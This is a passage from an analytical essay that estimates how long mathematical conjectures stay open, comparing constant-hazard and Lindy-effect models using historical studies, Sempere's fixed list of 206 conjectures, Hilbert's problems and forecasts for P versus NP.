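The Weibull curve may also have the wrong shape. Scholz (2008), in *Inference for the Weibull Distribution*, warns that it may not adequately describe a mixture of weak parts and parts that practically last for ever. For example, the average hazard rate of the gamma mixture with α = 2 and β = 100 falls by 45% between ages 10 and 100, about as much as the hazard rate of a Weibull with k = 0.74. But between ages 1 and 10, the Weibull's hazard rate also falls by 45%, while the mixture's falls by only 8%. An analyst who fits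 the Weibull to a list with many young problems could therefore underestimate the decline at older ages.

### Problems that never reach the list

All these methods assume that the list is a fair sample, but few lists are. Here is how three omissions would change the estimated rate in the invented example, in solutions per 100 problem-years.

| Version of the list | Rate before age 50 | Rate from age 50 | Mean wait at a constant hazard |
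|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.74 | 0.69 | 139 years |
| All open problems missing | 1.69 | 2.67 | 50 years |
| Only I and J missing | 0.98 | 1.82 | 83 years |
| Five more problems, each solved at age 2 | 1.92 | 0.69 | 71 years |

Solved problems may be easier to remember than open ones, because their solutions end up in textbooks. If the historian had never heard of problems I and J, the two oldest open ones, the hazard rate would seem to rise with age and the estimated mean wait would be 56 years too short. Clark and colleagues stress that standard methods work only if the cases that drop out of a study have the same prospects as those that remain, but a forgotten problem is probably less likely to be solved than the others. Collections of unsolved problems can instead make the wait look too long, if their editors delete the solved ones.

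The last row shows the effect of problems solved too quickly for anyone to record them as open. When someone asks a question and answers it two years later, it usually enters the literature as a theorem. If the true history included five such problems, the hazard rate would fall by almost two-thirds after age 50, but the historian's original list would show none of this decline. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many short-lived conjectures are missing from their own data.

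Other problems join a list only once they are famous, perhaps decades after someone posed them. If a problem takes 30 years to become famous, every problem on the list must have stayed open for at least 30 years, because one solved sooner would not have been listed. Counting those 30 years as waiting gives a hazard rate of zero at young ages, whatever the true rate was. The remedy is to count each problem only from the date it joined the list, starting at the age it had reached by then. Even so, the estimated wait will be too long for an ordinary problem if problems become famous because they are hard. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which Bergal wrote for the research group AI Impacts, raises this possibility for mathematics.

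A decline in the hazard rate is harder to see if the list leaves out old problems that are still open, leaves out problems that were solved quickly, or counts the years before a problem became famous. A decline that shows up despite these faults is therefore fairly good evidence that the hazard rate falls, whereas a flat curve is weak evidence that it is constant.

### Wrong dates and shared causes

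The start of a problem is often uncertain, because mathematicians may discuss a conjecture for years before anyone publishes it. Recording the start too late doesn't bias the estimated hazard rate if the true rate is constant, but it can hide a decline. If the true rate is 1/t at age t and every recorded date is 20 years late, problems with recorded ages of 10 and 100 are really 30 and 120 years old, so the measured rate falls fourfold between those ages instead of tenfold. Dates can also be too early, for example when a list credits a conjecture to a famous mathematician who only hinted at it. This adds years in which nobody was working on the precise question, so the estimated rate at young ages is too low, which can also hide a decline.

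When solutions share a cause, the main effect is that the estimate looks more precise than it is. The Kaplan–Meier method and the Weibull standard error both assume that solutions occur independently, but one new technique, or one AI system, may solve several problems at once. If 60 solutions came in groups of three, there might be only about 20 independent observations, and the standard error of k would rise from 0.10 to about 0.17. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) similarly points out that when real failures vary more than independent ones would, a calculation that assumes independence gives only a lower bound on how long to collect data to detect a change in the failure rate. Problems solved together can also create a false peak in the hazard curve if they are of similar age.

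### Which clock to use

The calculations so far measure waiting time in calendar years. One could instead measure it in researcher-years or computation spent, and this choice can change the shape of the hazard curve.

Suppose a problem has a constant hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 per researcher-year. If 1,000 researchers work on it, its hazard rate is 1% per calendar year. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, and the hazard rate is then 2% per calendar year.

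Growth can hide a decline as well. Suppose the median Lindy rule holds for effort, so that the hazard rate per researcher-year is 1 divided by the researcher-years already spent on the problem. If the number of researchers grows exponentially at rate g, the effort spent by age t is the initial number of researchers times (e^(gt) − 1)/g. The current number of researchers divided by this total is the hazard rate per calendar year:

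**g / (1 − e^(−gt))**

With g = 0.02, the hazard rate per calendar year is 3.2% at age 50, 2.3% at age 100 and 2.0% at age 200. Between ages 100 and 200, it falls by only 12%, while the rate per researcher-year falls by 88%. Someone who had only the dates would conclude that an old problem's chance of being solved in a given year hardly depends on its age.

How much this matters depends on how many problems researchers divide their time among. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the 1.8% growth of world population, which they used as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. If the number of problems grows as fast as the number of researchers, and researchers spread their time evenly, each problem receives the same effort every year, and calendar years are a reasonable measure of effort. However, as they acknowledge, world population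 probably understates the growth in mathematicians. Attention is also unlikely to be even, since a famous conjecture may attract more people every decade while an obscure one loses them.

Researcher-years are therefore the better unit of time in principle, but they are hard to count because many failed attempts leave no publication. To convert a forecast in researcher-years into a date, a forecaster also has to predict how many people will work on the problem.

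### Age and date

The Kaplan–Meier method lines up problems by age, so it ignores changes that come with the calendar date, such as new techniques. The textbook chapter accepts this kind of alignment only if the items themselves don't change during the period of observation. Suppose the true hazard rates per year were these:

| Period | Problems under 50 years old | Problems 50 or older |
|---|---|---|
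| 1900–1949 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1950–1999 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

In both periods, an old problem has half the hazard rate of a young one. But a historian who followed only the problems posed in 1900 would measure a hazard rate of 1.0% in both their first 50 years and their next 50, and would conclude that age makes no difference.

Pooling problems from many dates only partly fixes this. On a list that begins in 1850, old problems accumulate most of their unsolved years after 1950, when every problem is easier to solve. Suppose young problems contribute 4,000 problem-years in each period, while old ones contribute 1,000 in the first and 5,000 in the second. The pooled rates are then 1.5% for young problems and 0.92% for old ones, a drop of 39% when the true drop is 50%.

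An analyst has to compare young and old problems over the same years to isolate the effect of age, as in the earlier test with conjectures aged 50 and 200, and problems of the same age in different periods to isolate the effect of date. Clark and colleagues describe the log-rank test, which can make the second comparison for whole survival curves. At each age when someone solves a problem, the analyst calculates how many solutions to expect in each group if their hazard rates were equal, then compares the totals with the actual numbers. In their lung cancer example, 54 patients relapsed with chemotherapy and 70 without it, whereas equal hazards would have given 70.6 and 53.4. The hazard rate was therefore 42% lower with chemotherapy. An analyst would need roughly a hundred solutions to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large between two equal-sized groups of conjectures.

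Even within one period, problems of different ages may differ in kind because they were posed at different times. Problems aged 50 and 100 in the year 2000 date from 1950 and 1900. If those from 1900 were harder from the start, they would have a lower hazard rate in 2000 even if age had no effect, and the comparison would show a false Lindy pattern. Because a problem's age is always the current date minus its posing date, the historian can't separate steady trends in age, current date and posing date, even with a very long list. The historian has to assume something about one of these trends, for example that the problems posed in 1950 were as hard, on average, as those posed in 1900.

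## What do the historical studies of mathematical conjectures show?

Three studies have estimated how long mathematical conjectures stay open. If the hazard rate is constant, their results imply that mathematicians solve about 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.6% of open conjectures per year, and would solve half within about 53, 69 and 117 years respectively. The two larger studies fitted exponential curves and found nothing that clearly contradicted a constant rate. However, both used short lists from Wikipedia and could have missed a strong Lindy pattern.

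### Eighteen solved problems

The earliest estimate comes from *2011 preview*, which Arbesman and Courtland published in *New Scientist* in December 2010. They forecast when P versus NP would be solved, based on how long 18 solved mathematical problems had stayed open. P versus NP is a famous open problem that asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Arbesman and Courtland gave it roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024, which is 53 years after Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971. About half of their 18 problems were therefore presumably solved within 53 years.

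Hisano and Sornette recount that readers soon objected. One complained on the magazine's website that the sample contained only solved problems. This can make the wait look much shorter than it is. Suppose each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, and people pose 2% more conjectures every year. The true median resolution time is 69 years, but the median among the problems solved so far is only 23, because most conjectures were posed too recently to have waited long. In February 2011 the magazine printed a second objection, from a reader named Bolton, who argued that old waiting times are a poor guide to new ones because there are now far more mathematicians and they have better tools.

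The sample's median is about 53 years, well above 23, possibly because problems that stay open longer are more likely to become well known. With 18 problems and no open ones for comparison, the sample can't show which bias was larger.

### 144 conjectures from Wikipedia

Hisano and Sornette wanted a larger sample that included open problems. They started with Wikipedia's list of conjectures, which had about 160 entries, and searched for the original source of each date. They could not date 16 exactly. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette admitted they couldn't show the list was representative, but thought it better to work with the available data than to do nothing.

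They compared two curves, one for the resolution times of the solved conjectures and one for the current ages of the open ones, instead of using the Kaplan–Meier method. If people pose conjectures at a steady pace, this comparison shows whether the hazard rate changes with age. The number of open conjectures aged 100 depends on the share that stay open for 100 years, and the number of solved conjectures that took 100 years depends on that share multiplied by the hazard rate at age 100. If the hazard rate is constant, multiplying by it doesn't change the shape of the curve, so the two curves coincide. If the hazard rate falls with age, long durations are rarer among the solved conjectures than among the open ones.

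But the number of new conjectures in the Wikipedia data grew by about 2% per year between 1850 and 2000. As the previous section explained, this growth multiplies the number of solved problems with duration τ by e^(−0.02τ). It does the same to the number of open problems of age τ, so at long durations both curves must fall by at least 2% per year, whatever the true distribution. This limit is Hisano and Sornette's *exponential bound*.

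In the full dataset, the curve for open conjectures lay above the bound, which should be impossible if the growth model is right and the list is complete. Hisano and Sornette concluded that many conjectures with intermediate durations were missing. To reduce the problem, they discarded every conjecture with a duration or age below 20 years, leaving 42 solved and 80 open.

The cut removed 30% of the solved conjectures but only 5% of the open ones. With 2% growth and a hazard rate of 1%, about 45% of each group should have been below 20 years. The list therefore had especially few recent open conjectures, probably because a new conjecture takes a decade or two to become famous enough for an encyclopedia.

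After the cut, both curves followed the bound except at the four longest durations, and raising the threshold above 20 years did not change this. Hisano and Sornette argued that because the two curves coincided, the true distribution of resolution times must be close to exponential at long durations.

### The simulated histories

They then tried to reproduce the curves by simulation. They generated conjectures at random dates, with the number posed per year growing by 2% annually, and drew a resolution time for each from a chosen distribution. They adjusted the distribution until the simulated curves resembled the real ones and the simulation produced 42 solved conjectures for every 80 open ones. They repeated this for four families of distributions: the exponential, the lognormal, the inverse Gaussian (which describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a fixed level), and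 the Burr type III (which has a power-law tail like the Pareto curve's).

The best-fitting exponential had a rate of 0.01 per year. Distributions with exponential tails seemed to fit slightly better than those with power-law tails, but the differences weren't significant. Hisano and Sornette wrote that the shortage of data made it nearly impossible to tell which distribution was better, and they chose the exponential because it was the simplest. In the abstract, they wrote only that they "cannot really reject" it. About half a dozen solved conjectures departed noticeably from the model.

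The figure of 0.01 follows from the growth rate of conjectures and the numbers solved and open. If the number of conjectures posed each year grows by 2% per year for long enough, the numbers of solved and open conjectures also grow by 2% per year. With 42 solved conjectures, that means 0.02 × 42, or 0.84 new solutions per year. These come from 80 open conjectures, so the hazard rate is 0.84/80, or 1.05% per year.

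The estimated hazard rate therefore depends heavily on the assumed growth rate and the 20-year cut. It is proportional to the growth rate, so assuming growth of 1% instead of 2% would halve it. Without the cut, the same calculation on the original 60 solved and 84 open conjectures gives a hazard rate of 1.4% and a mean wait of 70 years instead of 95.

### Could the study have detected a Lindy pattern?

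An exponential-looking curve is weak evidence against the Lindy effect here, because growth in the rate at which conjectures are posed would make the curves look roughly exponential at long durations even if the Lindy effect held. The only real evidence for a constant hazard rate is that the curves for solved and open conjectures coincide, since growth affects both equally. But with a list this small, that comparison has a large margin of error.

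Suppose the hazard rate at age t is actually 1/(48 + t). This is a gamma mixture with α = 1 and β = 48 years, so the median remaining wait is 48 years plus the conjecture's age. With 2% growth, it also produces 42 solved conjectures for every 80 open ones above the age of 20. The table compares each model's predictions for a list of that size.

| | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
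| Hazard rate at age 20 | 1.05% | 1.5% |
| Hazard rate at age 200 | 1.05% | 0.4% |
| Solved conjectures that took over 50 years (of 42) | 17 | 13 |
| Solved conjectures that took over 100 years (of 42) | 4 | 2 |
| Open conjectures older than 50 years (of 80) | 32 | 34 |
| Open conjectures older than 100 years (of 80) | 7 | 9 |

In the second model, the hazard rate falls by almost three-quarters between ages 20 and 200, yet none of the expected counts differs by more than four between the models. Chance alone would typically shift the count of 17 by about three. The falling hazard rate would move the two curves slightly further apart, but not enough to see reliably in a plot of 122 conjectures, especially if the list had gaps.

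Both models also fail for the oldest conjectures. Each predicts less than one solved conjecture that took over 200 years, but the list includes Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350. A thick tail could explain this. Hisano and Sornette suggested instead that the number of conjectures posed may not have grown steadily. If growth was slower in earlier centuries, there would be more old conjectures than the model allows, whatever the hazard rate. The longest durations should be the best evidence for or against a Lindy pattern, but they are also the most affected by errors in the growth model.

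### The AI Impacts study

Bergal's study for AI Impacts is simpler. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, along with the dates they were posed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020 and estimated the survival function with the Kaplan–Meier method. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted closely, though the page's summary rounds the half-life to about 100 years. Unlike Hisano and Sornette's approach, the Kaplan–Meier method doesn't require an assumption about how fast the number of conjectures posed each year grew.

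The fit is less convincing. AI Impacts used LOGEST, a spreadsheet function that fits a straight line to the logarithms of the survival estimates. It weights every point equally, even though the early points are based on many conjectures and the late ones on few. Bergal acknowledges that the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points and could easily be inaccurate.

The fit excludes the final point, at 750 years. The survival estimate there is zero, because the oldest conjecture on the list had been solved and no open one had lasted as long. Zero has no logarithm, so LOGEST could not use it. Bergal says the point seems to agree reasonably well with the curve, which leaves 1.2% of conjectures open at 750 years. A fit that divided the number of solutions by the total years of waiting could have included this conjecture.

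AI Impacts did not report fitting any other curve. A Lindy curve with the same median would be hard to distinguish from the exponential for the first century:

| Age | Still open, exponential | Still open, Lindy curve 117/(117 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 74% | 70% |
| 117 years | 50% | 50% |
| 234 years | 25% | 33% |
| 351 years | 13% | 25% |

The two curves stay within about four percentage points of each other until age 117. After that they separate quickly, and by age 351 twice as many conjectures are still open on the Lindy curve as on the other. If the close fit continues that far, it is some evidence against a Lindy pattern this strong, though it is limited because the estimates at those ages come from only a few conjectures.

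Bergal also lists several biases that affect which conjectures people remember. Forgetting old problems that nobody solved would make the estimated wait too short, while the greater fame of hard problems would make it too long. Bergal doesn't estimate the size of these biases, so it's unclear whether the estimate is too short or too long overall.

AI Impacts' 2020 update may have missed some solutions. The spreadsheet appears to contain no conjecture proved between 2014 and 2020. If the list had about as many open conjectures as Hisano and Sornette's 84, AI Impacts' own hazard rate would imply about three solutions in those six years and only a 5% chance of none. A hazard rate of 1% would imply about five solutions and less than a 1% chance of none.

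Solutions missing from the list would make the estimated half-life too long, but probably not by much. If the list contained about 60 solutions, adding five would raise the estimated hazard rate by 8% and reduce the half-life from 117 years to about 108.

### Why the estimates differ

Hisano and Sornette reported an annual rate, while AI Impacts reported a half-life. For a constant hazard rate h, the mean resolution time is 1/h and the half-life is 0.693/h, so the results convert as follows.

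| Study | Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Mean resolution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland | 1.3% | 53 years | 76 years |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% | 69 years | 100 years |
| AI Impacts | 0.59% | 117 years | 169 years |

The first row assumes that Arbesman and Courtland's 50% meant a median of 53 years and that their distribution was exponential. It deserves little weight because it is based on so few problems, all of them solved. The difference between the other two rows is harder to dismiss, since both studies used conjectures from Wikipedia and collected them within about two years of each other.

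Some of the difference may come from Hisano and Sornette's growth rate. When the hazard rate is constant, the curves for solved and open conjectures should fall at the growth rate plus the hazard rate. With 2% growth and a 1% hazard rate, they should fall by 3% per year. But after the 20-year cut, both real curves followed the bound, which falls by only 2% per year.

The growth rate would have to be about 1.3% and the hazard rate about 0.7% to produce both a 2% fall and 42 solved conjectures for every 80 open ones. The half-life would then be about 100 years, much closer to AI Impacts' result. This calculation is rough, and it conflicts with Hisano and Sornette's direct estimate of 2% growth since 1850. Still, many of the longest waits began before 1850, and Hisano and Sornette note that world population growth has varied a great deal over the last few centuries.

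A falling hazard rate could also contribute to the gap. AI Impacts' method gives a lot of weight to the oldest conjectures, so if old conjectures have lower hazard rates, it should produce a longer half-life than a method based on the total numbers of solved and open problems. The gap is in the direction that a Lindy effect would predict, but the missing solutions or differences between the lists could have the same effect.

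Few people have tried to settle the matter since. The journal version of the 2012 paper, Hisano and Sornette's *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013), has a more cautious title. In its abstract, they keep the rate of 0.01 but write that population growth "essentially hides the true distribution". The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists only one later work that cites the published paper. The main later discussion, a blog post about P versus NP, did not refit the data.

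### The forecasts for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette ended their 2012 paper by giving P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They described the earlier figure of 50% as rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

The 41% is the chance, as judged in 1971, that a problem posed that year would be solved by 2024. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the chance of a solution within those 53 years is 1 − e^(−0.53). By 2012, however, the problem had been open for 41 years, and under a constant hazard rate those years don't affect the forecast. Only the 12 years from 2012 to 2024 matter, so the chance as judged in 2012 was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

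The paper also says the forecast accounts for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant hazard rate of 1% per year gives 41% without any such adjustment. If the rate had started at 1% in 1971 and grown by 2% per year, the same calculation would have given 61%. The abstract of the journal version contains no forecast for P versus NP.

Arbesman and Courtland's 50% forecast may have the same fault. If their distribution was close to exponential with a median of 53 years, the problem, still open at the end of 2010, had about a 17% chance of being solved by the end of 2024. No solution had appeared by then, but this is weak evidence about which model is better, since even with a 50% chance of a solution, there would be none half the time.

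Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, noticed that Hisano and Sornette's model conflicts with Gott's reasoning about Broadway shows. By that reasoning, which gives the median Lindy rule, a conjecture that someone hears of at a random moment in its life has a 75% chance of staying open for at least another third of its current age. For a conjecture aged 87, that means a 75% chance of at least 29 more years, while Hisano and Sornette's constant hazard rate of 0.01 gives slightly less than 75%. The two models roughly agree at that age but diverge as the conjecture gets older. At age 200, the Lindy rule gives a 67% chance of another century, and the constant hazard rate gives 37%.

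Lipton and Regan also compared the Lindy rule with a hazard rate of 0.02, which they thought fitted better once the short-lived conjectures were gone. At that rate the conflict begins at age 43. But the 2% line in Hisano and Sornette's plot is the growth bound, which describes how fast people pose new conjectures, not how fast they solve old ones. So the conflict is real, but weaker than this part of the post suggests.

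The post also shows how much the Lindy rule's forecast depends on when an observer first hears of a problem. Regan heard of P versus NP in 1979, when it was eight years old, so under the rule he would have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within weeks or months of Cook's statement and would have expected a solution almost at once. He would have been 99.9% confident of one by 2019, when the problem was still open. Neither was a random observer, since researchers tend to hear of problems in their field early.

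The starting date matters too. Lipton and Regan mention that one could date the problem to 1956, when Kurt Gödel described it in a letter to John von Neumann. Counting from then, they gave even odds that the solution would come between 2040 and 2208. A different starting date changes the Lindy forecasts but has no effect on the forecasts from a constant hazard rate:

| Model | Solved 2012–2024, if open in 2012 | Solved in the ten years from 2026, if open in 2026 |
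|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 | 11% | 9.5% |
| AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years | 7% | 6% |
| Median Lindy rule, counted from 1971 | 23% | 15% |
| Median Lindy rule, counted from 1956 | 18% | 12.5% |

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, 55 years after Cook stated it. AI systems had by then helped to settle several related problems, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported widespread speculation about whether P versus NP would be next. Two leading complexity theorists considered these events and made opposite forecasts.

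In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He was impressed by new AI-written proofs that set lower limits on the resources certain computations need, including a result about matrix multiplication that he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Lance Fortnow disagreed eight days later in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), writing that he didn't expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. He had explained part of his reasoning in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), about the proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every fast program. The algebraic result provides no technique for doing that, because it concerns only computations built from additions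 and multiplications, which could be much weaker than ordinary programs.

A reader of Computational Complexity replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days. The reader argued that anyone confident that AI will fail would have to be equally confident that people would fail for centuries. If time is measured by the amount of research done, 200 years of research at the historical pace would give an 86% chance of a solution at a hazard rate of 0.01, even if it all took place within one calendar year. The median Lindy rule would give 78%, counting from 1971. Fortnow would presumably reject both figures, since he thinks mathematicians have no good approach to the problem and that more effort of the present kind won't produce one.

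## How do the predictions fare on lists of problems fixed in advance?

We can't yet tell from fixed lists whether mathematicians solve old problems more slowly than newer ones. The largest test designed in advance covers 206 conjectures, but its author does not appear to have published a score. Hilbert's and Smale's lists are older, but they are so short that changing one disputed date can remove a trend. They do show that mathematicians solve the problems on some lists about ten times as fast as those on others.

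### What a fixed list avoids

The historical studies took their conjectures from lists that editors had compiled in retrospect, which probably left out forgotten problems and quickly solved ones. The compiler of a fixed list writes down the problems at one date and follows all of them forward. Nobody knows on that date which ones mathematicians will solve, so solved problems can't dominate the list just because people remember them better. A problem that everyone loses interest in stays on the list and counts as open. The known listing date also makes it easy to leave out the years a problem spent becoming famous.

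Even when a list is fixed in advance, someone has chosen the problems on it. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale listed 18 problems for the coming century. He looked for problems he knew personally, with simple and preferably precise statements, whose solutions would matter a great deal to mathematics. Such problems are probably harder than average, so a slow rate of solution on Smale's list is weak evidence about ordinary conjectures. Listing a problem can also change its chance of being solved. Four of Smale's problems became Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each with a million-dollar reward, which may have drawn more people to work on them.

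Neither effect spoils a comparison of old and new problems on the same list, provided the compiler chose both by the same standard. That is a big assumption, because an old problem may be listed for its reputation and a recent one because it looks important to current research.

### Sempere's 206 conjectures

In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (January 2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere set out to test the rule on conjectures that were still open. The list of conjectures comes from Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems as it stood on 1 November 2022. Six days later, Sempere uploaded the list to the Internet Archive as *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), with a file explaining why some entries were rejected. The upload makes the list hard to change later.

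Sempere left out problems without a substantial Wikipedia article, because dating them or tracking their solutions would have been too difficult. Sempere also left out many conjectures about prime numbers and a section on combinatorial games, mostly because the entries were too short. Some of the remaining dates are approximate. Where several problems were equivalent, Sempere dated them from the oldest formulation, which raises their age and lowers their chance of being solved under Laplace's rule.

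The forecasts treat each calendar year as one trial. Sempere's code draws a random number for each conjecture to determine whether it gets solved, counts the solutions, and repeats this 10,000 times. The averages are about what the rule would give if all 206 conjectures were 54 years old. The last two columns below give the expected numbers of solutions under the two constant hazard rates from the previous section, Hisano and Sornette's 0.01 per year and Bergal's half-life of 117 years.

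| Window | Laplace's rule, average | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Laplace's rule, 98% range | Hazard rate of 0.01 | Half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, to November 2025 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 years, to November 2027 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 years, to November 2032 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 19.6 | 11.9 |

Sempere promised to become more sceptical of using Laplace's rule in arbitrary domains if the count fell outside the 99% range. The widest published range is the 98% one, which is a lenient test. If the true hazard rate were a constant 0.01, the three-year count would still be 4 or more about 86% of the time, so Laplace's rule would usually pass. It would pass about two-thirds of the time after five years and half the time after ten. A half-life of 117 years would be easier to distinguish from Laplace's rule, since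 the ten-year count would reach 20 only about 2% of the time.

### Why a total can't test the effect of age

Even a perfect match with Laplace's rule would not show that old conjectures have a lower hazard rate. If every conjecture on the list had the same constant hazard rate of 1.7% per year, we would expect 10.2 solutions after three years, 16.8 after five and 32.2 after ten, each within about one solution of the Laplace average. The total depends only on the average hazard rate, and many different relations between age and hazard rate give the same average.

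The five- and ten-year totals could not separate the two views either if only six solutions turned up in the first three years. Sempere planned to deal with a miss like this by adding *pseudo-counts*, imaginary extra years of failure, until the rule gave the right three-year total, and then checking the adjusted rule against the later totals. The rule would need about 40 of these extra years, which play the same role as β in the gamma mixture. It would then predict about 10 solutions after five years and 19 after ten, while a constant hazard rate of 0.01 predicts 10.0 and 19.6.

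Splitting the list by age would help. Suppose half of the 206 conjectures were 35 years old and half were 120. This simplified list has nearly the same Laplace total as the real one.

| Solved within ten years | 103 conjectures aged 35 | 103 conjectures aged 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Constant hazard rate of 1.6% | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Chance would typically shift the gap between the two groups by about five, so a gap of 14 or 15 would be fairly strong evidence for the Lindy view. After three years, Laplace's rule predicts only about 8 solutions in one group and 2 or 3 in the other, and chance typically shifts the gap by about three, so the three-year data could offer weak evidence of an age effect but probably not establish one. The dataset already includes the year of each conjecture, so this comparison requires no new data.

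### Objections and replies

One reader of the forum version of Sempere's post asked how a rule without units could produce a forecast in years, when a day or a Martian year would serve equally well as a trial. Sempere replied that the length of a trial hardly matters for old conjectures. For a conjecture that has been open for 20 years, yearly trials give a 1/22 chance of a solution in the next year, or 4.5%. Sempere got 4.8% for monthly trials by applying the first month's chance to all twelve months. The chance falls slightly after each failed month, so the exact figure is 12/253, or 4.7%.

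The reader at first disagreed, predicting that monthly trials would make Sempere's figures twelve times smaller, but withdrew the objection after realising that the conjectures were not new. The unit does matter for a new conjecture. One that has been open for a year has a 33% chance of being solved in the next year with yearly trials and a 48% chance with monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil's unit-free version can't be used for a conjecture that has only just been posed.

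A reader raised the more serious objection that the conjectures' fates are correlated, so the experiment is more like a single draw from the possible annual solution rates than 206 separate draws. Sempere agreed but still expected the result to be informative. The published ranges do not account for this correlation, because the code treats the conjectures as independent. If the rate for the whole list typically varied by 30% from one three-year period to another, the 90% range for the first window would widen from 6–16 to roughly 3–18, and would then include the numbers expected under both constant hazard rates.

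Correlation distorts a comparison of ages less. If a good period for mathematics raised every conjecture's hazard rate by 30%, the ratio between the rates for old and young conjectures would stay the same. A new technique would still distort the comparison if it helped one age group more, for example by solving several recent problems in a single field.

The first critic also doubted that success with conjectures would show much about Laplace's rule elsewhere, because the rule would plainly fail for human life expectancy. The original post had already suggested repeating the experiment on other topics. In the comments, Sempere defended the rule as simple and perhaps more robust than a model of how many mathematicians there are and how hard each problem looks, but admitted liking it less than before because it doesn't account for the structure of what it is used to forecast. The critic seems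 right to doubt that the result would carry over. A good score would justify using the rule on well-known conjectures, but other subjects would need their own tests.

Another reader asked whether mathematicians had tried to square the circle in every year between antiquity and 1882, when it was proved impossible. If they hadn't, the problem's calendar age overstates its years of failure, and Laplace's rule would have given it too low a chance of being resolved. A third thought that "all conjectures" was a natural group for estimating a base rate, so a rule designed for ignorance would be unnecessary. Sempere agreed, but said someone would have to compile the data. The historical studies are attempts to do that, but their lists are less complete than one would want.

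### The unscored window

The first window closed in November 2025. The post still had no score attached in October 2026, and no one else seems to have published one. Mathematicians certainly solved some well-known problems during the three years:

- Robert Burklund, Jeremy Hahn, Ishan Levy and Tomer Schlank found counterexamples to the telescope conjecture, the last open one of a famous group of conjectures in topology.
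- David Smith and three co-authors found a single tile that covers the plane but only in patterns that never repeat.
- Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Alexander Zimin disproved the bunkbed conjecture about random networks.
- Hannah Cairo disproved the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture in harmonic analysis.

Scoring the predictions properly would require checking all 206 entries, because some of these examples may not have passed Sempere's filters, and we can't infer from a few famous solutions how many obscure ones there were.

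It would also need a rule for dating solutions. David Martí-Pete, Lasse Rempe and James Waterman posted their work on Eremenko's conjecture, about the behaviour of repeated functions, in 2021, but the journal version appeared in 2025. Sempere says to drop any conjecture that turns out to have been solved before November 2022, so a case like this would count only if solutions were dated by publication. Partial solutions need a rule too. In 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, about the size of sets containing a line segment in every direction, but the conjecture remains open in higher dimensions. Laplace's rule and the 0.01 hazard rate differ by fewer than five expected solutions over three years, so a few decisions like these could change the result.

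The five-year count will be harder to interpret because its window includes the many AI-assisted solutions of 2026. A total above 24 would reflect a change in how mathematicians work, whatever the relation between age and hazard rate was before. Anyone scoring the first window now therefore has to use solution dates rather than check which problems are still open.

Sempere described another test that would avoid both the wait and most of the AI results. Someone could take the Wikipedia page as it stood in 2015, use the solutions up to 2018 to choose the number of pseudo-counts, and check the resulting forecast for 2022. Sempere didn't attempt this because checking the status of each problem would have taken too long. Splitting the problems by age would make this a test of the Lindy view too.

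### Hilbert's problems

David Hilbert's 23 problems, which he drew up for the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1900, have a much longer record. Two of them, on the foundations of geometry and the further development of the calculus of variations, are too vague ever to count as solved. For the other 21, the result depends on how strictly one judges the solutions.

A strict count includes nine problems with generally accepted solutions. A generous count adds five on which mathematicians disagree. One of these is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms, and opinions differ on whether that solves Hilbert's problem. Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) notes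 that a lecture at the 2026 congress was due to cover new research on the hypothesis, 63 years after Cohen's result.

The table gives the number solved in each period out of those still open at its start, with the hazard rate in brackets.

| Period | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1949 | 4 of 21 (0.43% per year) | 5 of 21 (0.54% per year) |
| 1950–1999 | 5 of 17 (0.69% per year) | 8 of 16 (1.47% per year) |
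| 2000–2024 | 0 of 12 (0% per year) | 1 of 8 (0.51% per year) |

In both counts, the hazard rate rose in the second half of the twentieth century and fell after 2000. The Lindy view predicts the fall, but the fall is only weak evidence for it. If the strict count's average rate for the twentieth century had continued, we would expect 1.6 more solutions by 2024, with about a 20% chance of none.

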